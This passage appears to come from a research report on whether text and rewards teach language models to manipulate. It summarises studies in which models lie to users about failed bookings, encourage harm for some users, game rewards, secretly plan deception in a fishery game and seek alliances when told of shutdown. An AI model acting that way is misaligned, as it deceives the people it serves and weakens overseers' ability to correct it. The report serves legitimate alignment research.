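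The analogy with advice books is loose in one important respect. The adviser in the stories harmed the person he was advising, whereas Greene sides with his reader against everyone else. An Assistant that picked up Greene's conduct might serve its users loyally and help them exploit other people, which would look much like the behavior that copying would produce.

The training was also far more concentrated than pretraining. In most of the experiments, the model learned to write the stories as its own replies to users. When the researchers trained a base model directly on the stories, similar characters still had more influence, but mixing in text resembling a pretraining corpus substantially weakened the effect. Manipulative advice is a small, scattered part of such a corpus. The experiments show that text about humans can change the Assistant, but not that it does so when it makes up a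 realistic share of the training data.

The results are also hard to explain with the persona selection model. Talking about bees is not a trait of any familiar character, and a story about another character gives no direct evidence of who the Assistant is. *Story Imprinting* suggests that a language model attaches a habit to a general type, such as the helpful adviser, and that the Assistant shows the habit because it belongs to that type.

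In the mixture formula, this changes how often an ordinary persona manipulates, not how much weight the schemer has. Suppose the schemer's weight in the invented example is already down to 1%, and filtering lowers the ordinary rate from 2% to 1%. The overall rate would fall from 2.8% to 1.8%, more than twice the drop from halving that weight. Post-training that only suppressed schemers would not affect this kind of influence.

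### Rewards as a rival cause

Manipulation may instead come mainly from what developers reward after pretraining. Carroll and colleagues say the simplest way for language models to become manipulative is by imitating internet text, but they expect a significant portion of the manipulation AI systems learn in practice to come from training incentives.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a safety-trained Llama 3 model that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios and trained it repeatedly on approval from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see them, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user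 out of the trip.

In a therapy scenario, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

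The pretraining text was the same before and after, so the rewards caused the change. However, Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad conduct, and they describe one of their four scenarios as unrealistic. The experiment shows that rewarding a model with user approval can teach it to manipulate, but not how much of the manipulation in commercial models comes from such rewards.

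*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used more ordinary goals. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for a simulated audience. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages the audience preferred and the reasons it gave. They instructed the models to stay truthful. The table shows how often another model judged the messages false or misleading, and how far above 50% each trained model's win rate was against its untrained version.

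| | False or misleading, before | False or misleading, after | Win rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | 0.52 points |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | 5.93 points |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | 3.04 points |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 4.87 points |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.51 points |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | 2.43 points |

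The study's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Qwen's 40% increase in misleading sales pitches amounts to about four more pitches in a test of 1,024 products. Falsehoods rose in five of the six cases; in the sixth, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Larger gains in popularity tended to go with larger increases in falsehood (a correlation of about 0.59), but six cases are too few to rule out chance. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change came from pleasing the audience and how much from the extra training.

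A model may also learn to pursue reward for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. It used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated articles and memos that state a chosen claim. One copy of each version was trained on documents stating that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy was trained on documents stating the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

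The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The documents described what the grader rewards and what the leadership wanted, not how any AI behaves, so simple copying is an unlikely explanation. The experiment measured broken promises in coding tasks by unreleased versions of one model, so the result may not apply to how a finished assistant treats a house buyer.

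### Telling text from reward

If pretraining text causes the tendency to manipulate, the tendency should appear before any training with rewards, and models pretrained on different text should still differ after identical post-training. Their tactics should also resemble those in the text they were trained on. If an assistant used Greene's favourite ploys where they gained it nothing, reward would be hard to credit as the cause.

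If reward causes a model's manipulation, the manipulation should increase during reinforcement learning and be aimed mostly at the people who reward it, as it was in the therapy scenario. It should also change with the model's beliefs about what the grader will reward. A model pretrained without manipulative advice should end up about as manipulative as one pretrained with it, if both get the same reinforcement learning.

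Both could be true, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already tries. Williams and colleagues relied on random sampling to find responses that users liked better, so the safety-trained model must have produced some slightly manipulative ones by chance. Pretraining text may have helped determine which ones. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe a related effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies traits that the reward does not target. They model it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. A manipulative tone could spread this way if persuasive answers happened to have it.

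A simple model by the research group Geodesic shows how the starting point can matter. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a system chooses strategy $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and receives reward $r_i$. Training changes the strategy's score $\theta_i$, which determines its probability, at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose an honest pitch and a manipulative one sell equally well, and the system starts by using them 30% and 10% of the time, with weaker pitches making up the rest. The honest pitch then gets three times the push, so its lead grows. If the starting probabilities were the other way round, the manipulative pitch would pull ahead. The reward is indifferent between the two, and pretraining could decide which one wins.

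The outcome changes if manipulation earns more reward than honesty. Geodesic also modelled a choice between doing a task properly, which succeeds 80% of the time, and cheating, which always earns the reward. A system that rarely cheated at the start first learned to do the task properly, but switched to cheating with enough training. *Physics of RL*, a blog post about another toy model, finds that more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. If real models behave like this, filtering manipulative advice would help most where honesty and manipulation earn about the same reward, and might only delay the problem where manipulation earns more.

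## Fine-tuning on bad advice and on documents about exploitation

Training copies of the same model on different documents can separate the effect of text from the effect of reward. Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, so most fine-tune a finished assistant instead, training it briefly on a small set of examples.

### Wrong advice and general malice

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers discovered it in the experiment described earlier, when they trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code.

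In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, careers, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 unrelated questions.

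Training on any of the sets of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. A response counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

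Training on subtly wrong answers, which contained more technical detail, caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious errors. The grading may explain some of this difference. The grader classed absurd answers as incoherent, and Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new ones. Models trained on obvious errors gave more incoherent answers, so more of their answers were replaced. Still, bad advice was clearly harmful to train on even when it sounded plausible and professional.

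To look for the cause inside the model, the researchers also used a sparse autoencoder trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data, and found a feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. This fits the persona selection model, in which fine-tuning brings out characters that the language model learned in pretraining. It does not establish which pretraining documents the toxic persona came from, or whether removing them would have prevented it.

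Deliberately wrong medical advice also betrays the person who asked for it, so for a model that learns to give it, the advice is good evidence of a malicious character. Greene means his advice to help the reader, so a model trained to give it would probably not tell a user who needs money to rob a bank.

### Which examples do the damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some pieces of bad advice matter more than others. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of the wrong career advice from Wang and colleagues' data. Afterwards, about 45% of its answers to the 44 questions were misaligned.

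They then estimated how much each example had contributed. Let $\phi$ measure the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, and let $w_m$ be the weight of example $m$ in training. The influence of the example is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, z_m),$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the trained model's parameters, $\ell(\theta^*, z_m)$ is the loss on the example and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. Put simply, an example has high influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes misaligned answers more likely. The exact calculation is too expensive for a large model, so the researchers used approximations and checked them by removing examples and retraining.

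| Removed from the training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The ranking was therefore informative, but removing the worst fifth helped only a little. Even a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced as much misalignment as the full set. In this setting, a filter that missed one bad example in twenty would not reduce misalignment. Missed examples would matter less in pretraining, because they would be mixed with much more other text, and Wang and colleagues found that misalignment depends on the fraction of wrong answers in the mix.

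It is unclear what makes an example influential. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for subtlety, potential harm and other properties. Influence correlated moderately with how overconfident and how clearly wrong an example was, which is in some tension with the earlier finding that subtle errors are slightly worse. Removing the 20% of examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

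The ranking also varied between models. For career and education advice, influence scores from different models sometimes correlated negatively, although scores from two training runs of the same model agreed well (0.75 to 0.85). A developer who used a small model to find the most damaging advice might therefore remove the wrong documents for a larger one.

### A Machiavellian office worker

An independent researcher has tested training data much closer to manipulative advice. The training set was 6,000 questions and answers in which a Machiavellian character deals with workplace situations. A second model removed examples with openly malicious intent, leaving mostly calm advice about gaining influence. The researcher fine-tuned two of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on this set.

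The trained model sought power even in contexts unrelated to office work. When asked how to make a quick buck, it made the harmless suggestion of freelance work, then advised the user to build a loyal following and become indispensable. When told that its overseers might shut it down, it proposed an open audit of its conduct while forming alliances with people who could speak up for it.

A language model judge rated the fine-tuned model's answers from 1 to 100, and they averaged 54 for power-seeking and 46 for open misalignment. The original model had scored low on both. The researcher concluded that the model had become power-seeking without much general misalignment, but the scores support the second part of that conclusion less well, because misalignment rose a great deal too. The test questions also put the model in charge of things like scarce fuel or a gaming guild, where almost any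 decisive answer can look like a bid for control.

The experiment compared the fine-tuned model only with the untrained model. A copy trained on 6,000 ordinary answers about office life would have shown how much of the change came from the Machiavellian content. Even so, this is the closest match to the genre among the fine-tuning experiments, and it suggests that training on advice about gaining influence may produce a model that is strategic but rarely says anything shocking. Tests for emergent misalignment, which look for open malice, could miss such a model.

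### Documents about what users want

All of these experiments trained the model to give bad answers. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) instead asked whether training a model on documents that describe AI users as likely to exploit others changes how the model treats people.

They began with 1,625 scenarios from OpenAI's and Anthropic's public reports on how people use AI. Each scenario combines a field, a role and a task, such as a researcher surveying the literature. For each scenario, a language model wrote sets of four matching documents, such as news articles, policy briefs or forum threads. The documents in each set share a setting, a format and people's names, but differ in the motive they give for most use of AI.

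| Version | Users' main motive | Why the researcher surveys the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Helping others | To make findings accessible to colleagues and the public |
| Self-advancing | Legitimate personal goals | To build expertise and a career |
| Task-instrumental | Getting the task done | To have a finished list of themes |
| Antisocial | Gaining advantage by deception, coercion or breaking rules | To hide contrary evidence and mislead funders |

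Each version contained 12,358 documents, or about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to train three copies of Qwen3-32B on each version. The antisocial documents report that people exploit one another, but do not recommend it or explain how to do it. In the opening table's terms, they depict manipulation, sometimes with mild criticism.

When shown statements that users mostly want to exploit others, the antisocial models endorsed them 98% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model. Telling the models that their training had included false information did not remove the differences between them. The researchers also used unrelated sentences about cities and translations to find a direction in the original model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. Along this direction, each trained model represented its own version's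 claims as truer than the other versions' claims.

The antisocial models' trust in people in general also fell, from 4.0 to 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, although the documents were only about people who use AI.

### Trusting a stranger with ten dollars

In the trust game, the model has $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount sent is tripled, and the other player decides how much to send back. Before choosing, the model may see a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player was either generous or kept almost everything. In some versions, a random device sets the amount sent back.

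| Record | Who decides the return | Original model | Prosocial models | Antisocial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | A person | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Generous | A user of AI assistants | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Generous | A random device | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Exploitative | A person | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Exploitative | A random device | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial models sent $7.2 when a device with a poor record controlled the return, but almost nothing when a person with the same record did, so they were not simply stingy. They also sent less to people who use AI, the group in the documents, than to other people, even when the record was generous.

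Distrust is different from manipulation, and sometimes it is good judgement. Someone who has kept nearly everything ten times will probably do so again, so the antisocial models made the sensible choice and the prosocial models looked gullible. Despite their low trust scores, the antisocial models sent $3.5 on average to a stranger with no record, more than the original model's $1.5. Fine-tuning on any of these documents may have changed how the models handle the game in ways unrelated to trust.

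Distrust did affect how the models treated ordinary users. The antisocial models saw bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, while the others saw it in at most 2%. As expected, the antisocial models helped slightly less with harmless requests, but surprisingly, they helped more with malicious ones. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help), they scored 0.27 on malicious requests, compared with 0.03 for the original model. They apparently came to regard exploitation as the normal purpose of a request, and so as a weaker reason to refuse.

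### Deception at the lake

The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from a simulated fishery. Five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each has the goal of maximising its own long-term income. Every month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double before the next month, so if the stock is $S_t$ and the group takes $H_t$ in total,

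$$S_{t+1} = \min\big(100,\; 2(S_t - H_t)\big).$$

If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. Groups of five copies of the original model did this and lasted the full 12 months in all five runs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one member with a prosocial model, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. When the replacement was an antisocial model, no group did, and the groups survived 3.7 months on average.

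The collapses are weaker evidence of manipulation than they look, because one month of overfishing by a single agent can ruin the group unless the others cut back, even if that agent never lies. The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10 each. That leaves 36.7 tons, which double to 73.4. If all five agents then took only 10 tons each, the remaining 23.4 tons would double to 46.8, too little for another five catches of 10.

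The agents' private notes are better evidence of manipulation. In all 15 runs, the antisocial agent planned in its first month to mislead the others. It later broke its stated promise in 32 of 39 cases. In one run, an agent called Luke took 30 tons. When the others challenged him, he promised to take 10 the next time, but privately settled on 12 because the excess could pass for a minor oversight. Afterwards he told the others that he hadn't meant to upset the balance. He did the same the next month, and the lake collapsed in the fourth month.

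Nobody had asked Luke to deceive anyone. He hid what he was doing, and the others objected whenever they noticed, which fits the definition of manipulation used here. The deception didn't serve his income goal, since he caught about 69 tons before the collapse and would have caught 120 by taking 10 tons a month for a year. The original model had the same goal and cooperated, so the goal alone doesn't explain the deception.

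The 15 runs, however, came from only three trained models, so they are not 15 independent tests of the training. The training also damaged the models' ability to play. They sometimes wrote fragments of articles where the simulation needed a number, and a short round of repair training reduced but did not eliminate this problem. Even groups of five prosocial models lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, worse than the original model. Format errors could explain some of the lost fish, but they are unlikely to explain a plan to disguise overfishing as a mistake.

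### Changed beliefs or a changed character

The model may deceive because it expects everyone else to. In another run, Luke reasoned that the fishermen's main goal was to gain an unfair edge through deception. The training documents describe AI users in almost exactly this way, but they never mention fishermen.

But a model that only had mistaken beliefs about people ought to behave better once its partners proved honest. This happened to some extent in the trust game, where the antisocial models sent twice as much to a person with a generous record. At the lake, however, Luke kept deceiving the other four agents even after they had all taken a fair share in the first month.

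The training seems to have changed the models' character too. When Kumar and colleagues gave them the TRAIT questionnaire, the Machiavellianism score rose from 22% to 96%, narcissism from 12% to 86% and psychopathy from 2% to 96%. The scores after training are far above what guessing would give. The models also became emergently misaligned. On eight open-ended questions, a judge's average rating of their alignment fell from 84 to 23 out of 100.

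The TRAIT scores have another possible explanation. Many of the questions come from someone who wants advice, and a model that believes its users want to exploit people may pick the exploitative answer to please them. This would also explain the greater help with malicious requests, but not the deception at the lake, where there was no user to please.

The researchers tried to test the character explanation directly. The difference between the prosocial and antisocial models' internal activity pointed towards personas such as the caregiver at one end and the saboteur and spy at the other. However, steering the models along the combined persona direction changed the amount they sent in the trust game by at most $0.09, and limiting their drift away from the usual Assistant character did not remove the gap. These tests covered stated beliefs and the trust game but not the fishery, so character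 could still drive the deception.

### Ruling out other causes

The antisocial documents are about AI users, but they also mention AI assistants, sometimes as tools for exploitation. A model might have learned from them that assistants behave badly, so Kumar and colleagues generated a second antisocial set that suppressed descriptions of the assistant's role and conduct. They also trained models on documents about misaligned AI to see whether those had the same effect.

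| | Original model | Antisocial documents | Antisocial, assistant's role suppressed | Documents about misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that users mostly exploit others | 7% | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| Machiavellianism | 22% | 96% | 95% | 29% |
| Alignment rating (0 to 100) | 84 | 23 | 30 | 85 |
| First-month plan to mislead, with one such agent | not reported | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
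| Groups with one such agent lasting 12 months | not applicable | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Suppressing the assistant's role made little difference to most of these results. The suppression was incomplete, and at least one remaining document described the AI system as optimised for a world of manipulation. But such lapses were uncommon, so they are unlikely to explain why the effects remained nearly as large.

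One result doesn't fit a uniformly antisocial character. In a version of the trust game where the other player could return nothing, the models trained on the second antisocial set gave a stranger $9.39 of their $10, while the original model gave nothing. A model can apparently pick Machiavellian answers 95% of the time and still give away nearly all its money, and it is hard to say what stable priority would explain both.

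The documents about misaligned AI are a weaker control than they seem. Models trained on them scored as well aligned as the original, so the training had not made them generally misaligned. The comparison shows that these documents did not reproduce the antisocial profile, but it doesn't rule out that other text about bad AI could. Pretraining on such text is also a different experiment from fine-tuning on it. In 11 of 15 runs, the models still took more than their share of fish in the first month, but they described nearly every catch as cooperative and never wrote down a plan to deceive.

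As a further control, the researchers tested whether gloomy text alone could have caused the changes. They wrote emotional accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault, such as a late frost that killed every bud in a vineyard, and matching accounts of good luck. A model trained on the misfortunes did not start attributing bad intent to harmless requests. When describing users in its own words, it portrayed them as manipulative 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the antisocial models. But it sent less money in the trust game than the original model, so sadness may have had some effect there.

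This control has no fishery result because the misfortune model, when asked how many fish it wanted, often replied with a long sad story and no number. The model was also trained only once. There is therefore fairly good evidence that gloom cannot explain the distrust, but nobody has ruled it out as an explanation for the planned deception.

### How much text it took

Kumar and colleagues mixed the antisocial documents into ordinary web text to test whether the effects depended on such concentrated training. When the documents made up 1% of the tokens, the models endorsed the antisocial claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. That 1% consisted of about 130 different documents, together roughly as long as one book, each of which appeared about three times in training.

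The result at 1% concerns the models' statements about users. In the trust game, the average amount sent at this dose was $4.38, against $3.51 after purely antisocial training. The researchers did not report fishery or Dark Triad scores for the mixtures, so it is unknown whether so little text also leads a model to plan deception. The documents all repeated the same claim, and the model was trained on them just before the test. A book's worth of manipulative advice scattered through 500 billion tokens of pretraining would probably have a much weaker effect.

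### A second model

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments on another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The beliefs changed just as strongly. Antisocial training again produced the highest Dark Triad scores and the lowest alignment rating, but the fishery results were less clear.

| Groups lasting 12 months | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
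| Four originals and one prosocial model | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Four originals and one antisocial model | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The antisocial agent was still worse than the prosocial one. But OLMo already managed the lake poorly, and even a group of five prosocial models always failed, so a collapse is weaker evidence of the agent's intentions. The OLMo models also had no repair training.

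OLMo's results also differed from Qwen's in the trust game. OLMo's antisocial models sent a stranger $1.1, less than their original model's $2.3, whereas Qwen's sent more than their original model. OLMo's antisocial models sent more to a device than to a person with the same poor record, but the prosocial models sent the device even more. The shift in beliefs and questionnaire scores therefore seems fairly general, while the behaviour depends a good deal on the model.

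### Whether criticism protects

If a model learns to manipulate from text that recommends manipulation, text that condemns it might have the opposite effect, and a developer would want to keep that text. An earlier Anthropic experiment gives this some support. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. They generated one set of documents about a fictional world in which Claude often does this, and another in which it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length and use its vocabulary about equally often, but neither contains examples of it.

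In the largest model of one series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. The results for a Claude Haiku model were similar. Since the two sets shared most of their vocabulary, the claim about Claude's conduct must have caused the difference. The pattern was less consistent in smaller models.

But the second set portrays an AI behaving well rather than criticising one that behaves badly. Both sets also made the largest model reason more often about how to maximise reward, with the rate rising from 0.5% to 7.3% after the first and to 2.2% after the second. Hu and colleagues think the second set had this side effect because some of it argues that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A model may learn to think about a goal even from text arguing that the goal requires good behaviour.

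Kumar and colleagues wrote their documents as plain assertions partly because Mayne and colleagues had found in 2026 that models can adopt claims that the training documents mark as false. A small follow-up experiment applied this to reward hacking by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on documents about ways to cheat in coding tests, either unchanged or with warnings at the beginning and end that the contents were false.

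Models trained on either version knew the tricks. During later reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, both groups tended to cheat more than models trained on neither, and at roughly similar rates. They mostly wrote the expected answers directly into their code instead of using the tricks from the documents, so knowing those tricks doesn't fully explain the cheating. With two runs per group and large differences between runs, the experiment can show only that the warnings gave no obvious protection.

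Labeling a claim false differs from criticizing behavior as immoral, though. A complaint about sellers who invent rival bidders confirms that they do it, so a model could learn both that sellers lie and that lying is wrong, or only that sellers lie.

The antisocial documents are some evidence that disapproval doesn't cancel the effect. They describe the users' conduct as deceptive, coercive and manipulative, and in one forum thread a commenter blames human greed. Training on them still produced models that lied to their partners. But the disapproval appears only in scattered remarks in text that mostly reports the conduct, and a thorough argument against manipulation might have a different effect. Researchers could test this, though none of these studies did, by generating three sets of documents about the same tricks, one recommending them, one reporting them and one condemning them, then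 training a model on each and comparing the models in situations such as the fishery.

Context can prevent broad misalignment in at least one case: fine-tuning on insecure code does not cause it when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. The request is part of the exchange, and it changes what the answer shows about whoever gives it. An editor's note at the top of a chapter by Greene would change little about the chapter's advice or the character who gives it.

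### The distance from an advice book

None of these studies put advice books into pretraining. The fine-tuning experiments on bad advice used answers in the assistant's own voice, so they trained the model to give bad advice itself. The antisocial documents were about other people, but they reported exploitation as a finding and never recommended it. No study here tested the effect of training on text that recommends manipulation in a human author's voice, as an advice book does.

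Nearly all the training text was also synthetic. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written text, the models became broadly misaligned only if the training had left them slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Human writing mixes motives, mistakes and decent suggestions, which may make it harder for a model to infer a single malicious character than it is from uniform, machine-written bad advice. This is a reason to expect Greene's writing to cause less misalignment than 6,000 synthetic answers.

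The order of training also matters. Most of these experiments changed a finished assistant and tested it immediately, whereas a model pretrained on advice books would still go through all of post-training. A little further training can suppress emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples did so fully in a model that had learned from insecure code.

Hu and colleagues came closest to the real training order by adding their documents to pretrained models before post-training. Realistic post-training removed the increase in the most harmful behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that grade the model's code, except that a little deceptive reasoning remained under one method. Milder effects, including a tendency to tell users what they want to hear about politics, sometimes survived in weaker form. The added documents totalled 150 million tokens about a single habit,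 far more concentrated than any genre in a normal corpus.

In a further test, models that showed very little reward-seeking after post-training were trained in a simple setting that rewarded hacking. All of them learned to hack, but those that had read the documents describing Claude as a reward hacker reasoned about reward substantially more often. The documents had a lasting effect that ordinary tests did not detect and that appeared once hacking was rewarded.

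## Removing, tagging or rewriting harmful text in pretraining

If documents can leave effects that ordinary tests miss, developers have a reason to deal with those documents before or during pretraining. Several research teams have tried this with insults, harmful instructions and dangerous science, but none targeted manipulative advice. Their results conflict on whether removing bad text makes a model behave better.

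### Training on scored text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn from undesirable text without imitating it. They split each document $x$ into segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$ (sentences or lines of code), and an automatic scorer gave each segment a score $R(x^i)$, higher for better text. Ordinary pretraining does not use these scores and maximises $\log p_\theta(x)$, which is the loss given at the start of this report with its sign reversed.

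Filtering learns only from documents whose average score is above a threshold $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Korbak and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same, so the filtered model read the remaining documents more than once.

Conditional training keeps every document but puts a tag $c^i$ in front of each segment:

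$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n), \qquad c^i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model learns what kind of text follows each tag. To get good text from it, the developer starts the model's output with the good tag. With a suitable scorer, the tip about inventing a second bidder would get the bad tag but stay in the corpus, so the model could learn both the trick and that it belongs with unwanted text.

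Sentence-level tagging also suits a book like Greene's. A chapter with three manipulative recommendations among a hundred sentences of anecdote may score well enough on average to pass a filter, but a tagger could still mark those three sentences.

The study also tested three other methods. Unlikelihood training learns from good segments in the usual way but lowers the probability of each token in bad segments by maximising $\log(1 - p_\theta)$. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution by $\exp(R(x^i)/\beta)$, so higher-scoring text counts for more, especially when $\beta$ is small. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the model's predicted score, which gives extra weight to text that scores better than predicted.

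### Where filtering won and lost

Korbak and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens for three tasks. They scored 4,096 samples of each model's writing and estimated the model's general ability from how closely its predictions matched those of a much larger model.

| Task | What the scorer penalises | Least bad text | Filtering's cost in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
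| Toxicity | Rude or insulting sentences | Conditional training, then filtering | Smaller |
| Privacy | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details | Conditional training, then filtering | Largest of any method |
| Code style | Breaches of Python's style guide | Filtering, then conditional training | Largest of any method |

The average toxicity score of the model's writing fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training, about thirteen times lower. Filtering was competitive with conditional training throughout. How much filtering hurt performance depended on the measure. On a test of working code, it was the only method to match ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. The two reward-weighted methods reduced bad text only slightly, and unlikelihood training worked well for toxicity but poorly for the other tasks.

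The researchers then had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad output. The worst prompts it found for the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. Filtering also worked well. But under every method, the replies kept getting worse over ten rounds of searching, with no sign of levelling off.

Introducing the tags early also helped. On the privacy task, conditional training throughout pretraining lowered the score to 0.0013. When the researchers trained a model normally and added the tags only in a later round of fine-tuning, the best scores were 0.0018 with a long round and 0.0023 with a short one.

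All of these numbers describe generated text, so the study measured outputs in the sense used earlier. The scorers that judged the samples had also guided training, which may make the methods look better than they are. A scorer that sees only the text can detect an insult or a phone number, but it cannot determine whether "another bidder is coming at four" is manipulative, because that depends on whether a bidder is coming. The models were base models, so the experiment did not test whether the improvement would last through the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

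### Rewriting as an alternative to deletion

Maini and colleagues used a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and did more than tag harmful text. Their classifier, which Minder and colleagues later used for their filtered model, scores each document from 0 to 5, and the score determined what happened to the document.

| Score | Examples from the scoring instructions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
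| 0 | Respectful language, with no violence, adult themes or illegal activity | Kept |
| 1 | Mild swearing, casual mentions of alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild financial or medical advice without a disclaimer | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, explicit adult themes | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed advice that could lead to harm | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
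| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instruction in illegal or harmful actions | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

A language model rewrote each document as something like a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between parent and child. It had to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive and make each sentence harmless on its own. A web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and why people did it. The refusals were dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and the other person politely declines. The moral lessons restated those dialogues as educational articles.

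The researchers also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text, about one for every twenty tokens. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

After standard safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, whatever text they were pretrained on. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to make models refuse less often even though it is unrelated to safety.

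| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse, by five percentage points, than training on everything, though chance variation between training runs could account for some of the difference. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The later gains are larger than this difference. When the researchers introduced the tags only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, so the timing of the tags seems to matter a good deal.

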